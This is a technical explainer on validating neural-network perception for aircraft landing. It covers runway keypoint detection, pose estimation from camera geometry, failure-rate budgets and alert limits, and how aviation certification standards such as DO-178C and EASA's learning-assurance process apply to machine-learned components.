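# Validating machine-learned perception for aircraft landing: position relative to the runway, object tracking and the standards that apply

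## How a camera and a neural network locate an aircraft relative to the runway

In vision-based landing, an onboard camera and a computer work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway during the approach. A neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following written rules, finds the runway in each picture. The computer then uses conventional geometry to calculate the aircraft's pose from the runway's place in the picture. The pose consists of three numbers for position and three angles for orientation, all measured relative to the runway. A pilot can read the result on a display, or an autopilot can steer by it. Someone must first show that the errors are small and rare enough for a landing, and that a warning follows when they are not.

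Established landing aids depend on equipment outside the aircraft. The Instrument Landing System (ILS) guides an aircraft along radio beams, so each runway needs its own transmitters. Satellite navigation needs far less equipment on the ground, but jamming, counterfeit signals and outages can disable it. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. They argue that a camera needs no outside infrastructure and differs enough from a satellite receiver to keep working when the receiver fails. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes a similar aim of landing aircraft automatically almost anywhere, without relying on every airport to have navigation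 equipment.

The independence is only partial, because the calculation needs surveyed runway data from a database, and Daedalean's prototype used GPS to help pick the runway at the start. An ordinary camera also does not replace an ILS in fog. Daedalean restricted its system to daylight and at least 4 km of visibility.

### From picture to position

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long and a camera with a 25 mm lens and 4000 × 3000 pixels, each 3.4 µm across.

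Each frame from such a camera holds 12 million pixels, and a distant runway covers few of them. A network called the detector scans the whole frame and draws a box around anything that resembles a runway. If it finds several candidates, the pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) takes the one with the highest confidence score. This rule is weak at an airport with parallel runways because the score doesn't indicate which runway the controller has assigned. Daedalean left the choice to the pilot or the flight plan. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) treats the same ambiguity as a flaw in the task, because a network with no cue for left, right or centre has no basis for choosing between them.

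The software then crops the image around the box and resizes the crop to a small square, because processing every pixel at full resolution would take too much computing. Daedalean's square measured 128 × 128 pixels. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) used 224 × 224. Shrinking the image reduces precision. At 1 km the near end of the example runway is about 368 pixels wide, too wide for a 224-pixel square, so the software must at least halve the image. When the image is halved, an error of half a pixel in the resized crop equals a whole pixel in the original frame.

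A second network locates the keypoints, which are runway features with known coordinates, usually the four corners. The network that Valentin and colleagues built in 2025 produces a coarse grid of scores for each corner, converts the scores to probabilities and takes the probability-weighted average position, which locates the corner at a finer resolution than the grid spacing. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. On validation images from LARD, a dataset of runway approaches, the mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on which of three standard networks the team started from. All three ran at 30 to 60 frames per second on a consumer laptop. A complete system would probably do worse, because the team cropped the images so that each contained the whole runway, which kept detector errors out of the test.

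Trees can hide the runway's corners, and the corners leave the picture when the aircraft is close to the ground. If the example camera points straight along the centreline, the two near corners pass out of the sides of the frame about 92 m before the threshold, the start of the runway. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) proposes predicting lines instead, but does not measure the effect on the pose. Daedalean's network predicted six quantities that together define the runway's outline: the two image coordinates of the vanishing point (where the runway's edges would meet if extended), three angles, and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold.

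A solver computes a pose for each frame from the keypoints, using the method described in the next part. A Kalman filter then combines the frames. It predicts the next pose from the last one and a model of how aircraft move, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated uncertainty. It cannot remove an error that every frame shares. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) used this kind of filter to halve the stated uncertainty of all three position coordinates on a single recorded approach. They used measurements at least a second apart because errors in consecutive frames are correlated and the filter assumes they are not.

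The final output resembles that of an ILS receiver. It gives the aircraft's horizontal and vertical deviation from the glide slope (the straight descent path to the runway), its position, the uncertainties and a validity flag. Daedalean's prototype sent these to a tablet in the cabin and to the aircraft's data bus. The position can also be one of several inputs to a filter that combines data from different instruments, as in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026).

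### Solving for the pose

The calculation rests on the pinhole model of a camera, in which light from each point travels in a straight line through the centre of the lens to the sensor. Let X be a point's distance ahead of the camera along the lens axis, Y its offset to the side and Z its offset up or down, all in metres. Its image falls at

u = f · Y / X  and  v = f · Z / X

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the picture, in pixels, and f is the focal length in pixels. For the example camera, f is 25 mm divided by 3.4 µm, or about 7,350. To get X, Y and Z from a corner's surveyed coordinates, the software shifts and rotates those coordinates according to the camera's pose, and the six unknowns enter the equations at this step.

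Perspective-n-Point, or PnP, runs the projection backwards. It looks for the pose from which the keypoints would appear closest to where the network placed them:

β̂ = the β that minimises Σₖ wₖ · ‖qₖ − proj(ξₖ | β)‖²

Here β is a candidate pose, β̂ is the solution, and Σₖ is the sum over all keypoints k. ξₖ is the real-world coordinates of keypoint k, proj(ξₖ | β) is the pixel position where it would appear from pose β, and qₖ is the pixel position the network predicted. The double bars denote the straight-line distance between these two pixel positions. The weight wₖ is normally 1/σₖ², where σₖ is the standard deviation the network outputs for that keypoint, so uncertain keypoints count for less. A solver such as the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm starts from a guessed pose, computes where the keypoints would appear, adjusts the pose to reduce the mismatch, and repeats until the mismatch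 stops shrinking.

Four corners supply eight numbers, two more than are needed to solve for the six unknowns. Because of the extra two, a misplaced corner usually causes differences between the reported and computed corner positions. These differences, called residuals, can be used for a check in flight. Three corners supply only six numbers, so this check isn't possible with them.

### What one pixel is worth in metres

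At 1 km, one metre of width covers about 7.35 pixels, so the 50 m wide threshold covers 368 pixels and one pixel of sideways error corresponds to 0.14 m. At 2 km, the threshold covers 184 pixels and one pixel corresponds to 0.27 m. This precision depends on knowing the heading accurately. A heading error of 0.01° shifts the whole image by 1.3 pixels, which at 1 km looks the same at the threshold as a sideways displacement of 0.17 m.

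Distance comes out far worse. If W is the runway's true width, d the distance and w the measured width in pixels, then d = f · W / w, and a small error δw in the measured width shifts the distance by about

δd ≈ d² · δw / (f · W)

A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance to the runway by 2.7 m at 1 km and 11 m at 2 km. Doubling the distance quadruples this error but only doubles the sideways error.

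The formula also needs the runway's true width, W, because a wide runway far away can look as wide in a single image as a narrow one close by. If the database gives 49 m for a 50 m runway, a system that takes its scale from the width will place the aircraft 20 m too close at 1 km, however sharp the image is. Balduzzi and colleagues saw this in flight, when a slightly wrong width made their system underestimate both distance and height. The glide slope angle, which depends on the ratio of the two, stayed within 0.3° of the reference.

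The estimate of distance along the track depends heavily on the runway's width because, as Bruvik and colleagues note, moving along the track and changing pitch (the nose-up or nose-down angle) shift the pixels in nearly the same way when the runway is seen from straight ahead. If the example camera starts 1 km from the threshold and 150 m up, then moves 10 m closer, drops 1.9 m and changes pitch by 0.02°, all four runway corners return to their original image rows. The main remaining change is that the near end of the runway is 3.7 pixels wider.

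An inertial unit, which senses rotation, can supply the orientation and remove much of this ambiguity. Bruvik and colleagues computed protection levels, which are bounds on the error that allow for an undetected fault, along a 3° approach. At 2 km, the bound on distance error exceeded 700 m when the solver also had to find the orientation, and fell below 140 m when the orientation was supplied. Distance was the least certain axis in both cases. Both bounds are much larger than the 11 m above because they allow for very rare noise and a badly misplaced corner. The smaller bound was computed as if the supplied angles were exact.

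Shallow viewing angles also make the task harder by compressing the runway's length in the image. Simple geometry gives the following results for the example camera, held level 1 km from the threshold of a flat runway.

| Camera height | Angle down to threshold | Image rows that the 3 km runway fills | Ground length per row, near end | Ground length per row, far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 8.5° | 827 | 0.9 m | 15 m |
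| 52 m | 3° | 289 | 2.6 m | 42 m |
| 17.5 m | 1° | 96 | 7.8 m | 124 m |

At 1° above the ground, an error of one pixel row at a far corner corresponds to about 124 m of runway. Quite different poses then produce nearly the same image, so a small pixel error can move the solver from one to another. Valentin and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit at about 1°, below which standard solvers may fail. A normal 3° approach is above that limit but still much less favourable than the 150 m position that Bruvik's team used for part of its results.

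### Why a learned model resists ordinary verification

Developers of conventional airborne software show that it is correct by tracing each requirement to particular lines of code and each line back to a requirement, with tests that cover both. The PnP solver and the filter can be checked this way, but the network cannot. Daedalean's runway network consisted of four copies with about 2.25 million adjustable numbers each. These numbers were all set during training, and no single one implements a requirement such as "output the runway geometry". The requirement is also hard to write out in full, because nobody can list in advance every picture that contains a runway, so in practice the training images serve as part of the specification.

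Mathematical proof has helped little so far. Researchers have proved safety properties for some neural network controllers, but Valentin and colleagues note that such methods often need strong assumptions and scale badly to complex problems with many inputs. A colour crop of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values.

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes a modular pipeline that separates image processing from the pose calculation, instead of using a single network to go from picture to pose. This separation can at least limit the problem, because an engineer can check the corner positions. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly argue that if the computed outline on their display fits the runway in the camera picture and the database is correct, the pose is also correct, regardless of what happened inside the network.

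Evidence that the network itself works has to come from controlling its data and training, and from testing it on images not used in training. Daedalean and the European regulator EASA organised the control of data and training into a procedure called the W-shaped process. Good test results apply only to images like those in the test. On an unfamiliar image, a network can output a badly wrong position with high confidence, and only a check in flight can catch that error.

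### The landing decision

Four terms describe the performance of a navigation system. Accuracy is how closely the reported position matches the true one in normal operation. Integrity is the assurance that the system either gives a usable position or warns in time that it cannot. Continuity is the probability that a system available at the start of an approach stays available until the approach ends. Availability is the share of time in which crews may use the system.

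A mean error of half a pixel describes accuracy but doesn't show how often the error is very large or whether a warning follows. These requirements also conflict. A stricter check on each frame improves integrity by rejecting more bad positions, but it also rejects more good ones, which can interrupt an approach or prevent it from starting.

The landing decision is whether to continue to touchdown or go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away. It is made at the decision height, where the aircraft must go around unless the conditions for landing are met. Who decides depends on how the aircraft uses the camera's output. In advisory use, the display shows the deviations and outlines the runway, while the pilot flies, looks out of the window and decides. A wrong position does harm only if the pilot follows it. In automatic use, the positions go to an autopilot, and the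 version that Balduzzi and colleagues consider has no human in the loop. A wrong position then causes a wrong control movement unless other equipment intervenes.

Neither version in the study covers the whole landing. The specified guidance ends 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, when an aircraft on a 3° slope that meets the runway at the threshold is about 29 m up and, at 70 knots, about 15 seconds away. A pilot can see the runway from there and has a little time to correct an error, but an autonomous aircraft needs another system to take over from wherever the camera's guidance has brought it. An error rate that is acceptable when the network feeds a cabin display may therefore be unacceptable when the same network feeds an autopilot.

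## Setting error limits and failure rates for a landing

Engineers begin setting requirements for a landing system with a functional hazard assessment. They list the system's functions, the ways each can fail, and how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard, then give each failure a severity class. A minor failure slightly increases the crew's workload or slightly reduces the safety margin. A major failure reduces the margin significantly, a hazardous one reduces it by a large amount, and a catastrophic one can destroy the aircraft and kill the people aboard. The more severe the class, the more rarely the failure may happen and the more strictly developers must control their work.

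### How severe each perception failure is

Balduzzi and colleagues made such an assessment for both the advisory and the automatic use of Daedalean's system, although they included the automatic use only as an example.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
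| Guidance wrong, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The advisory ratings are mild because the pilot can see the runway and land by eye. An autopilot that follows a wrong position may fly a working aircraft into the ground. Balduzzi and colleagues call for an independent cross-check from other sensors to prevent this. They rate a loss of monitoring as severely as wrong guidance because nothing would then warn of an error.

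The minor ratings for automatic landing assume that the aircraft has another way to land. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical system without that option. It uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. They rate both missing and misleading steering data as catastrophic, even when a human can override the autopilot. Switching off the guidance is therefore safe only while the aircraft can still go around or land by other means.

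Guidance to the wrong runway counts as wrong guidance without a warning. Balduzzi and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Theirs includes a crew selecting the wrong runway, the system locking on to another runway or to something that isn't a runway, and wrong runway dimensions in the database. A limit on pose error isn't enough, because a pose can be accurate relative to the runway in the picture even when that runway is the wrong one. The designer therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of locking on to any runway except the assigned one.

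Balduzzi and colleagues rate a false runway detection as minor when the system only advises the pilot, because the pilot sees a small picture of what the system has found and can reject it. Their list for automatic landing has no entry for false detections, although no pilot would be checking the picture.

Neither list includes a missed obstacle, and Daedalean's system has no function for detecting a vehicle or another aircraft on the runway. Hitting one during an automatic landing could also be catastrophic, so the designer has to assign obstacle detection to another function and assess it separately.

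### From severity to probability and assurance level

Paul and colleagues refer to the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309 for the probability of each class. By long-standing convention for large aeroplanes, the maximum rate per flight hour is 10⁻⁵ (once in 100,000 hours) for a major failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, so an automatic landing cannot depend on one unchecked camera. Guidance for small aeroplanes allows higher rates.

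The severity class also sets the development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how much planning, review, testing and independent checking the developers must do. Engineers use these levels because they can't look up a failure rate for design mistakes as they can for parts that wear out. Balduzzi and colleagues assign guidance and monitoring level C in the advisory system and level A in automatic landing. They assign runway detection level D in both. That is hard to defend for automatic landing, because locking on to the wrong runway can produce catastrophic guidance. Level D would be reasonable only if a more strictly developed function confirmed the runway.

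Each flight normally has one landing, so for one-hour flights, 10⁻⁹ per hour means one catastrophic failure in a billion landings. Testing alone can't show that a system meets this limit. If a system completes n approaches without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Developers would therefore need three billion faultless approaches, which would take about 5,700 years at one minute each. Showing the major-failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would still take 300,000 approaches, or about 208 days of continuous flying.

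Designers therefore divide the allowed failure rate between the network and a check that catches its errors. If the network is dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000, the check can miss at most one in 100,000 of those errors to keep the combined rate at 10⁻⁹ per approach. The check has to achieve this on the approaches where the network fails, and it will miss far more errors if the same glare or haze impairs both.

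The same problem affects redundant cameras. Paul and colleagues use three channels, with cameras on the nose and both wings, and require an announcement when all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. If the channels run the same network, an unfamiliar runway marking could cause the same position error in all three, so they would agree and trigger no announcement.

### What existing landing aids must meet

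Aviation authorities sort instrument landings into categories, mainly by decision height. Category I allows a decision height down to 200 ft (61 m) and Category II down to 100 ft (30 m). Category III allows a decision height below 100 ft or none. A lower decision height leaves the pilot less time to notice and correct an error, so the guidance must meet stricter requirements.

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, specifies accuracy, integrity, continuity, availability and time-to-alert for each type of satellite-guided operation. Time-to-alert is the longest permitted delay between the position becoming unsafe to use and the warning. In en-route flight, far from the ground, the horizontal position must be within 3.7 km of the truth 95% of the time, the integrity risk may be at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the time-to-alert is 5 minutes.

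Category I allows a time to alert of only 6 seconds. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, the European satellite correction service EGNOS meets this by allotting 5.2 seconds to the system and 0.8 seconds to the user's display. EGNOS engineers have studied reducing the time to between 1.5 and 5 seconds, which would allow approaches up to Category II. An aircraft flying at 70 knots on a 3° slope travels 216 m and descends 11 m in 6 seconds. At 140 knots, both distances double.

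ICAO's *Annex 10 — Volume I* (2018) sets the alert limits and the integrity and continuity values for Categories I to III. ICAO amends the Annex, so a designer should take these figures from the current edition.

Even the correct values don't transfer directly to a camera. According to the Philippine rules, CAAP (2023), the satellite requirements assume a receiver without faults, so they cover the satellites and the correction service but not failures of onboard equipment. In a camera system, the lens, the network and the solver are all on board and can all fail, so a designer who borrows a satellite figure should apply it to the whole camera system. The same rules add requirements beyond the general figures when a satellite system with a ground station supports Category III landings.

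### Deriving a limit for a camera

Enhanced flight vision systems show the pilot a sensor image on a head-up display. Standards for these systems cover landings in visibility as low as 300 ft along the runway, but the pilot interprets the image. Research on poses computed by a neural network has proceeded without an agreed alert limit. Bruvik and colleagues explain how to compare an error bound with an alert limit but don't choose a value for the limit. Balduzzi and colleagues name quantities that system requirements should fix, including the pose precision in each phase of the approach and the probability that the output stays valid when the error exceeds a set value. EASA describes its concept paper on machine learning as a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance.

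A designer can still work out a provisional limit from the landing itself. The example runway is 50 m wide, so its edge is 25 m from the centreline. If the main wheels are 3 m either side of the aircraft's centre and the designer reserves 10 m for wind and imperfect steering, that leaves 12 m for error in the reported sideways position.

Whether the camera meets this limit depends on the other instruments. At a distance of 2 km, Bruvik and colleagues calculated a bound of about 2.5 m on sideways error when another instrument supplied the orientation. When the solver also had to find the orientation, the bounds on sideways and height errors were between 24 and 52 m. With a 12 m limit, the same camera and network would be available in the first case and unavailable in the second.

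Height needs its own limit because, on a 3° slope, each metre of height error moves the landing point by 19 m. If the slope meets the runway 300 m beyond the threshold, the aircraft should cross the threshold at a height of about 16 m. The bound on height error at 2 km, with the orientation supplied, was about 6 m. If an error that large lasted until the threshold, it would use up more than a third of the clearance and move the landing point by about 115 m.

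The distance limit can be looser because 19 m of distance error affects the path as much as 1 m of height error, so the bound of almost 140 m at 2 km is equivalent to about 7 m of height. A limit for a real aircraft would also depend on its size, the terrain and the wind, and would become tighter closer to the ground.

### From one approach to one frame

A limit on failures per approach doesn't directly say how often a single frame may fail. At 30 frames a second, a 60-second approach contains 1,800 frames. Suppose each frame has a false-alarm probability p of 10⁻⁵, any one frame can raise the alarm, and the frames are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is then

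1 − (1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1,800 · p ≈ 1.8%

This is one false alarm in every 56 approaches, or about one every two weeks for an aircraft that lands four times a day. To bring the rate down to 10⁻⁵ per approach, the designer would have to limit it to 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ per frame.

Consecutive frames aren't independent, because they show almost the same scene. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, during the training approaches, their network's errors had to be 2.7 to 3.5 seconds apart to count as unrelated for the five outputs they list. A 60-second approach therefore contains about 20 independent samples. If false alarms came in 3-second blocks, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a false alarm during an approach would be 0.02%, compared with 1.8% if frames were independent. The average number of alarming frames would stay the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer approaches.

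The 3-second figure describes typical errors, and the rare errors that trigger alarms may behave differently. A designer who hasn't measured those rare errors can keep the 1.8%, because adding up the probabilities for all the frames gives an upper limit however strongly the frames are correlated. For undetected errors, the same method divides a budget of 10⁻⁹ per approach into about 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ per frame.

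Bruvik and colleagues use illustrative budgets of 10⁻⁵ each for false alarms and for hazardous misleading information, but don't state whether these budgets apply to a frame or a whole approach. They split the budget for misleading information equally between ordinary noise and badly misplaced corners. They assume that the network badly misplaces any given corner with probability 10⁻⁴, so about four frames in 10,000 contain one such fault. The check can then miss at most one in 80 of these faults without exceeding their half of the budget.

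The same design fails under a budget of 10⁻⁹. At the fault rate Bruvik and colleagues assume, the network would misplace two corners at once in about six of every 100 million frames. A check based on four corners can't be relied on to detect two simultaneous faults, so double faults alone exceed the budget by a factor of 60. This estimate assumes that corners fail independently. If the network mistakes a road for the runway's edge, it may misplace two corners together, which would make double faults more common. They note that nobody has yet calibrated these fault rates for neural networks as satellite operators have for their signals.

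### Rejecting too much and trusting too much

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the check less strict. When the system solves for a full pose from four corners, a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ per frame puts the threshold at a combined residual of 4.8 times the stated noise. Reducing the rate to 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ per frame raises the threshold to about 6.2. A fault about a fifth larger can then go undetected with the same probability, and the part of the error bound that covers faults grows by the same proportion. If the larger bound exceeds the alert limit, the system has to declare itself unavailable, so reducing false alarms can also reduce the number of approaches on which the crew can use it.

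Another option is to wait for several consecutive bad frames before acting. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the probability that their system would lose track of the runway if the network missed it in 10% of frames. Over 5 minutes at 6 frames a second (1,800 frames), the probability was 1.6% if the system dropped the track after five consecutive misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it waited for ten.

That improvement by a factor of 100,000 holds only if misses in different frames are independent. If glare hides the runway for two seconds, the network misses 12 frames in a row and the system loses the track under either rule. Waiting ten frames at 6 frames a second also takes 1.7 seconds, during which the system extrapolates the position without new measurements. That is more than a quarter of the 6 seconds allowed for a Category I warning, and it exceeds a 1.5-second limit.

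How strict the check should be depends on what happens after a rejection. A pilot using the system for advice in daylight can ignore a false alarm and land by eye, so a fairly strict check does little harm. In an automatic landing, a false alarm may force a go-around, which uses fuel and time and adds some risk, but an undetected error could be fatal. That favours a strict check while the aircraft is high enough to climb away. In the runway-alignment system of Paul and colleagues, losing the guidance and following wrong guidance are both catastrophic, so moving the threshold reduces one danger but increases the other. Reducing both requires better measurements or an independent source of position.

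## Meeting the standards for machine-learned components

Developers of aircraft systems usually win approval by following industry standards that regulators recognise. Four standards cover most of the work on a landing system. SAE International, a US engineering body, publishes ARP4754B on developing aircraft and their systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. RTCA, another US body, publishes DO-178C on software and DO-254 on electronic hardware. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation electronics standards, publishes equivalents under its own numbers.

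### Where the existing standards stop working

ARP4754B starts from the functions of the whole aircraft. Developers assign each function to a system, write requirements for it, check that the requirements are correct and complete, and show that the finished system meets them. Much of this still works for a landing camera. A 12 m limit on sideways error is clear and testable whether or not the system contains a neural network, and EASA keeps ARP4754B for this upper level. The difficulty starts at lower levels, where developers would normally break the limit into written rules for recognising a runway corner, because a trained network has no such rules. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives further advice on applying the standard, but the advice is not a regulatory requirement.

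Under DO-178C, developers refine the requirements until a programmer could write the code from them without further information. They must trace the code to the requirements and test it to a depth that depends on the assurance level. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

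A program that runs a network passes the statement test almost immediately because it performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. A single image, whether or not it shows a runway, executes nearly all of the code. Developers therefore learn nothing from statement coverage about the network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. DO-178C lets developers keep numbers in a separate data file if they verify that each value is correct. They can check a table of runway widths against a survey, but a single weight has no correct value to check against. The drafting committee's presentation of the planned new standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies the same gap.

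DO-254 calls for comparable evidence about electronic hardware. EASA considers the existing guidance sufficient for several kinds of chip but not for graphics processors, on which many networks run. The internal parts of a graphics processor interfere with one another in complicated ways, so its processing time is hard to predict. A landing system needs a guaranteed maximum processing time because an aircraft at 70 knots moves 3.6 m in a tenth of a second.

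ARP4761A gives methods for safety assessment, including the hazard assessment and fault trees described earlier. Engineers put failure rates for hardware into a fault tree but rely on the development process to make software errors rare enough. This approach does not cover a network's errors, because the network can put a runway corner in the wrong place even when the camera, processor and code all work as designed. The fault tree needs a probability for that error, and neither the hardware data nor the development process provides one.

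SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to address such gaps. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlines what a new standard would have to contain. SAE International says the document analyzes how and why developers cannot rely on the existing standards.

### The W-shaped process and the evidence it needs

EASA's proposed solution is learning assurance, a set of planned activities to show that a learned component's data, training and performance are adequate. Conventional development is drawn as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W, made of two Vs. The first covers requirements, data, training and tests of the trained network. The second covers turning the network into software for the aircraft and testing it on the aircraft's own computer.

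The process covers both the network and the conventional software that prepares its input and handles its output. EASA's concept paper illustrates the process with Daedalean's advisory landing system, drawing on two earlier studies. EASA did not expect the example to meet every objective, and its shortfalls are useful to anyone planning a real application.

Developers first write a plan explaining how they will meet each objective. They then write the requirements for the learned component, covering safety, function, security, interfaces and the detection of unfamiliar images. They also define its ODD, the conditions for which they design and test it. In the landing example, the parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and image brightness and contrast. Developers also set requirements for the data, including how accurate the labels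 must be and how independent the test images must be from the training images. The evidence from this stage is the documents and a record that suitable experts reviewed them. The example is weak here because Daedalean's studies never set out the complete system and component requirements, and EASA notes that a real assessment would depend on them.

Some requirements emerge only later. For instance, if training shows that the network needs a minimum image contrast, the developers must pass that requirement back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. Otherwise the aircraft could operate in light that the network cannot handle, and the safety assessment would not account for it.

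In the data management stage, developers collect and label the images and divide them into training, validation and test sets. They must be able to trace every image to its source and reproduce each change made to it. Daedalean's annotators marked the four runway corners in each image. Reviewers checked samples under ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods, and compared the labels with other data. One group prepared the training and validation images and another prepared the test images, which nobody labelled until the test phase.

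For safety-related systems, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other sets. This rule is not strict enough for video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical but count as separate data points. Daedalean therefore considered whole landings and runways when dividing its images, so that the validation and test sets both included runways on which the network had not trained.

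Before training starts, developers record the network's design, the training method, the error measures and the acceptable level for each measure. Recording these in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. EASA does not currently accept networks that keep learning in service, so developers must also confirm that theirs will not. They also state how far their case relies on the training software being correct. Daedalean trained with TensorFlow, an open-source library, on a cluster of graphics processors. It planned to rely on these tools as little as possible and to test the finished network instead.

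During the training stage, developers record how the error fell and how the network performed on the validation images. They also need evidence that the result was not due to luck. Daedalean repeated the training on different subsets of its images and compared the scores. A large difference would have meant that the network depended heavily on a small part of the data.

Developers then test the trained network on images it has never seen. In the landing example, the requirements limit the distribution of errors over sequences of frames. Daedalean calculated how errors in the network's output affect the pose, so that it could convert a limit in metres into a limit in pixels. If the network fails and the developers change it in response, they may have to build a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

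This stage must also include snow, fog, images from outside the ODD and adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network. EASA's example covers robustness partly with saliency maps, which highlight the areas of a picture that most affect the output. A map can show that the network relies on a building beside the runway, but it doesn't measure how large the position error becomes in fog, which a real application would need to know.

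During implementation, engineers convert the trained network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run. They may store its numbers less precisely to save memory and time, but they must show that each change keeps the network's behaviour within a stated tolerance. DO-178C and DO-254 apply again at this stage, because the converted network is ordinary software running on ordinary hardware. The evidence includes its memory use and the longest time it can take to process a frame.

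The engineers then repeat the tests on the target computer, first with the learned component alone and then with the real camera and the rest of the system connected. Daedalean did not reach this stage. Its test flights used uncertified commercial graphics processors, and the example only describes how the company would test the final hardware.

Before finishing, developers check the testing itself, including whether it covered every pair of ODD parameters. The eight parameters in the landing example form 28 pairs. If each parameter is divided into five ranges, there are 700 combinations to cover across the pairs, compared with 390,625 across all eight parameters together. Testing pairs is practical, but it can miss a problem that needs three conditions at once, such as evening light and haze at long range. The developers then return to ARP4754B and verify the original requirements on the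 complete system.

Developers keep the data, tools and trained networks under version control throughout. Daedalean did this with checksums that reveal any change to a file. In service, the operator or manufacturer has to record enough data to tell whether performance is declining. For a landing system, EASA suggests comparing the camera's output with GPS and ILS and saving the cases where the difference is larger than their precision can explain.

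A team that starts from a network trained by someone else must also assess whether the network's original purpose and operating conditions suit the new use, and whether its documentation is good enough. If a commercial or open-source network is poorly documented, the team may have to produce the missing training evidence itself, which could be harder than training a new network.

EASA considers that Daedalean's advisory system could meet all of these objectives without an additional layer of protection against the remaining risk. The example does not demonstrate this, because it lacks the full requirements and the tests on production hardware.

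### Does a good process establish a failure rate?

A developer could complete every stage and still not know how often the network will make dangerous errors. Regulators accept this for conventional software because a correct program gives the right output for every input it was designed to handle. But a network that passes all its tests will still make errors on some ordinary images, and an engineer cannot determine from evidence of careful work whether that happens once in a thousand approaches or once in a million.

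EASA's reply is that the process has to produce numbers as well as documents. If the safety assessment needs a probability, the performance tests must supply a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs. Developers can choose an error measure that matches the hazard, such as the share of frames in which the sideways error exceeds 12 m. They must then add a margin for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate in development, E_in, and the error rate in service, E_out. A generalisation bound has the form

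P( |E_out − E_in| < ε ) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap allowed for and δ is the probability that the true gap is larger. One classical result gives

ε = √( [ d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / N )

where N is the number of independent training images and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the network can fit.

For a network like Daedalean's, this margin is far too large to be useful. Under the rough assumption that d equals the 2.25 million weights in one copy, reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 280 billion images, or nearly 300 years of video at 30 frames a second, even if every frame were independent. A margin of 0.01 would still be a thousand times larger than a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is challenging.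 It suggests using a large, separate test set instead, because the resulting bound doesn't depend on the network's complexity.

EASA's more convincing answer is to restrict what the network may do. It will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, and designers may not use the common method of lowering a function's level by splitting it between independent parts and developing each less strictly. In a large aeroplane, level C normally applies where a failure would be classed as major. Testing the permitted failure rate at that level would take 300,000 faultless approaches, which is conceivable, while level A would take billions. The objection still holds for the most critical uses, and EASA has in effect conceded this by excluding them for now.

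The restriction rules out the network in the automatic landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues assigned to level A, as well as the runway steering system of Paul and colleagues. The advisory system may be acceptable, depending on the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues rated its worst failure as major, while EASA's example allows for failures up to hazardous, which normally require level B in a large aeroplane. Guidance for small aeroplanes can permit a lower level for the same severity, and Daedalean designed its system for general aviation.

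### ED-324/ARP6983, the planned industry standard

The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE is writing a single standard, which SAE will number ARP6983 and EUROCAE will number ED-324. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) described the development process intended as the core of that standard. SAE's number for it was then AS6983, and the change from AS to ARP marks a move from a standard to a recommended practice.

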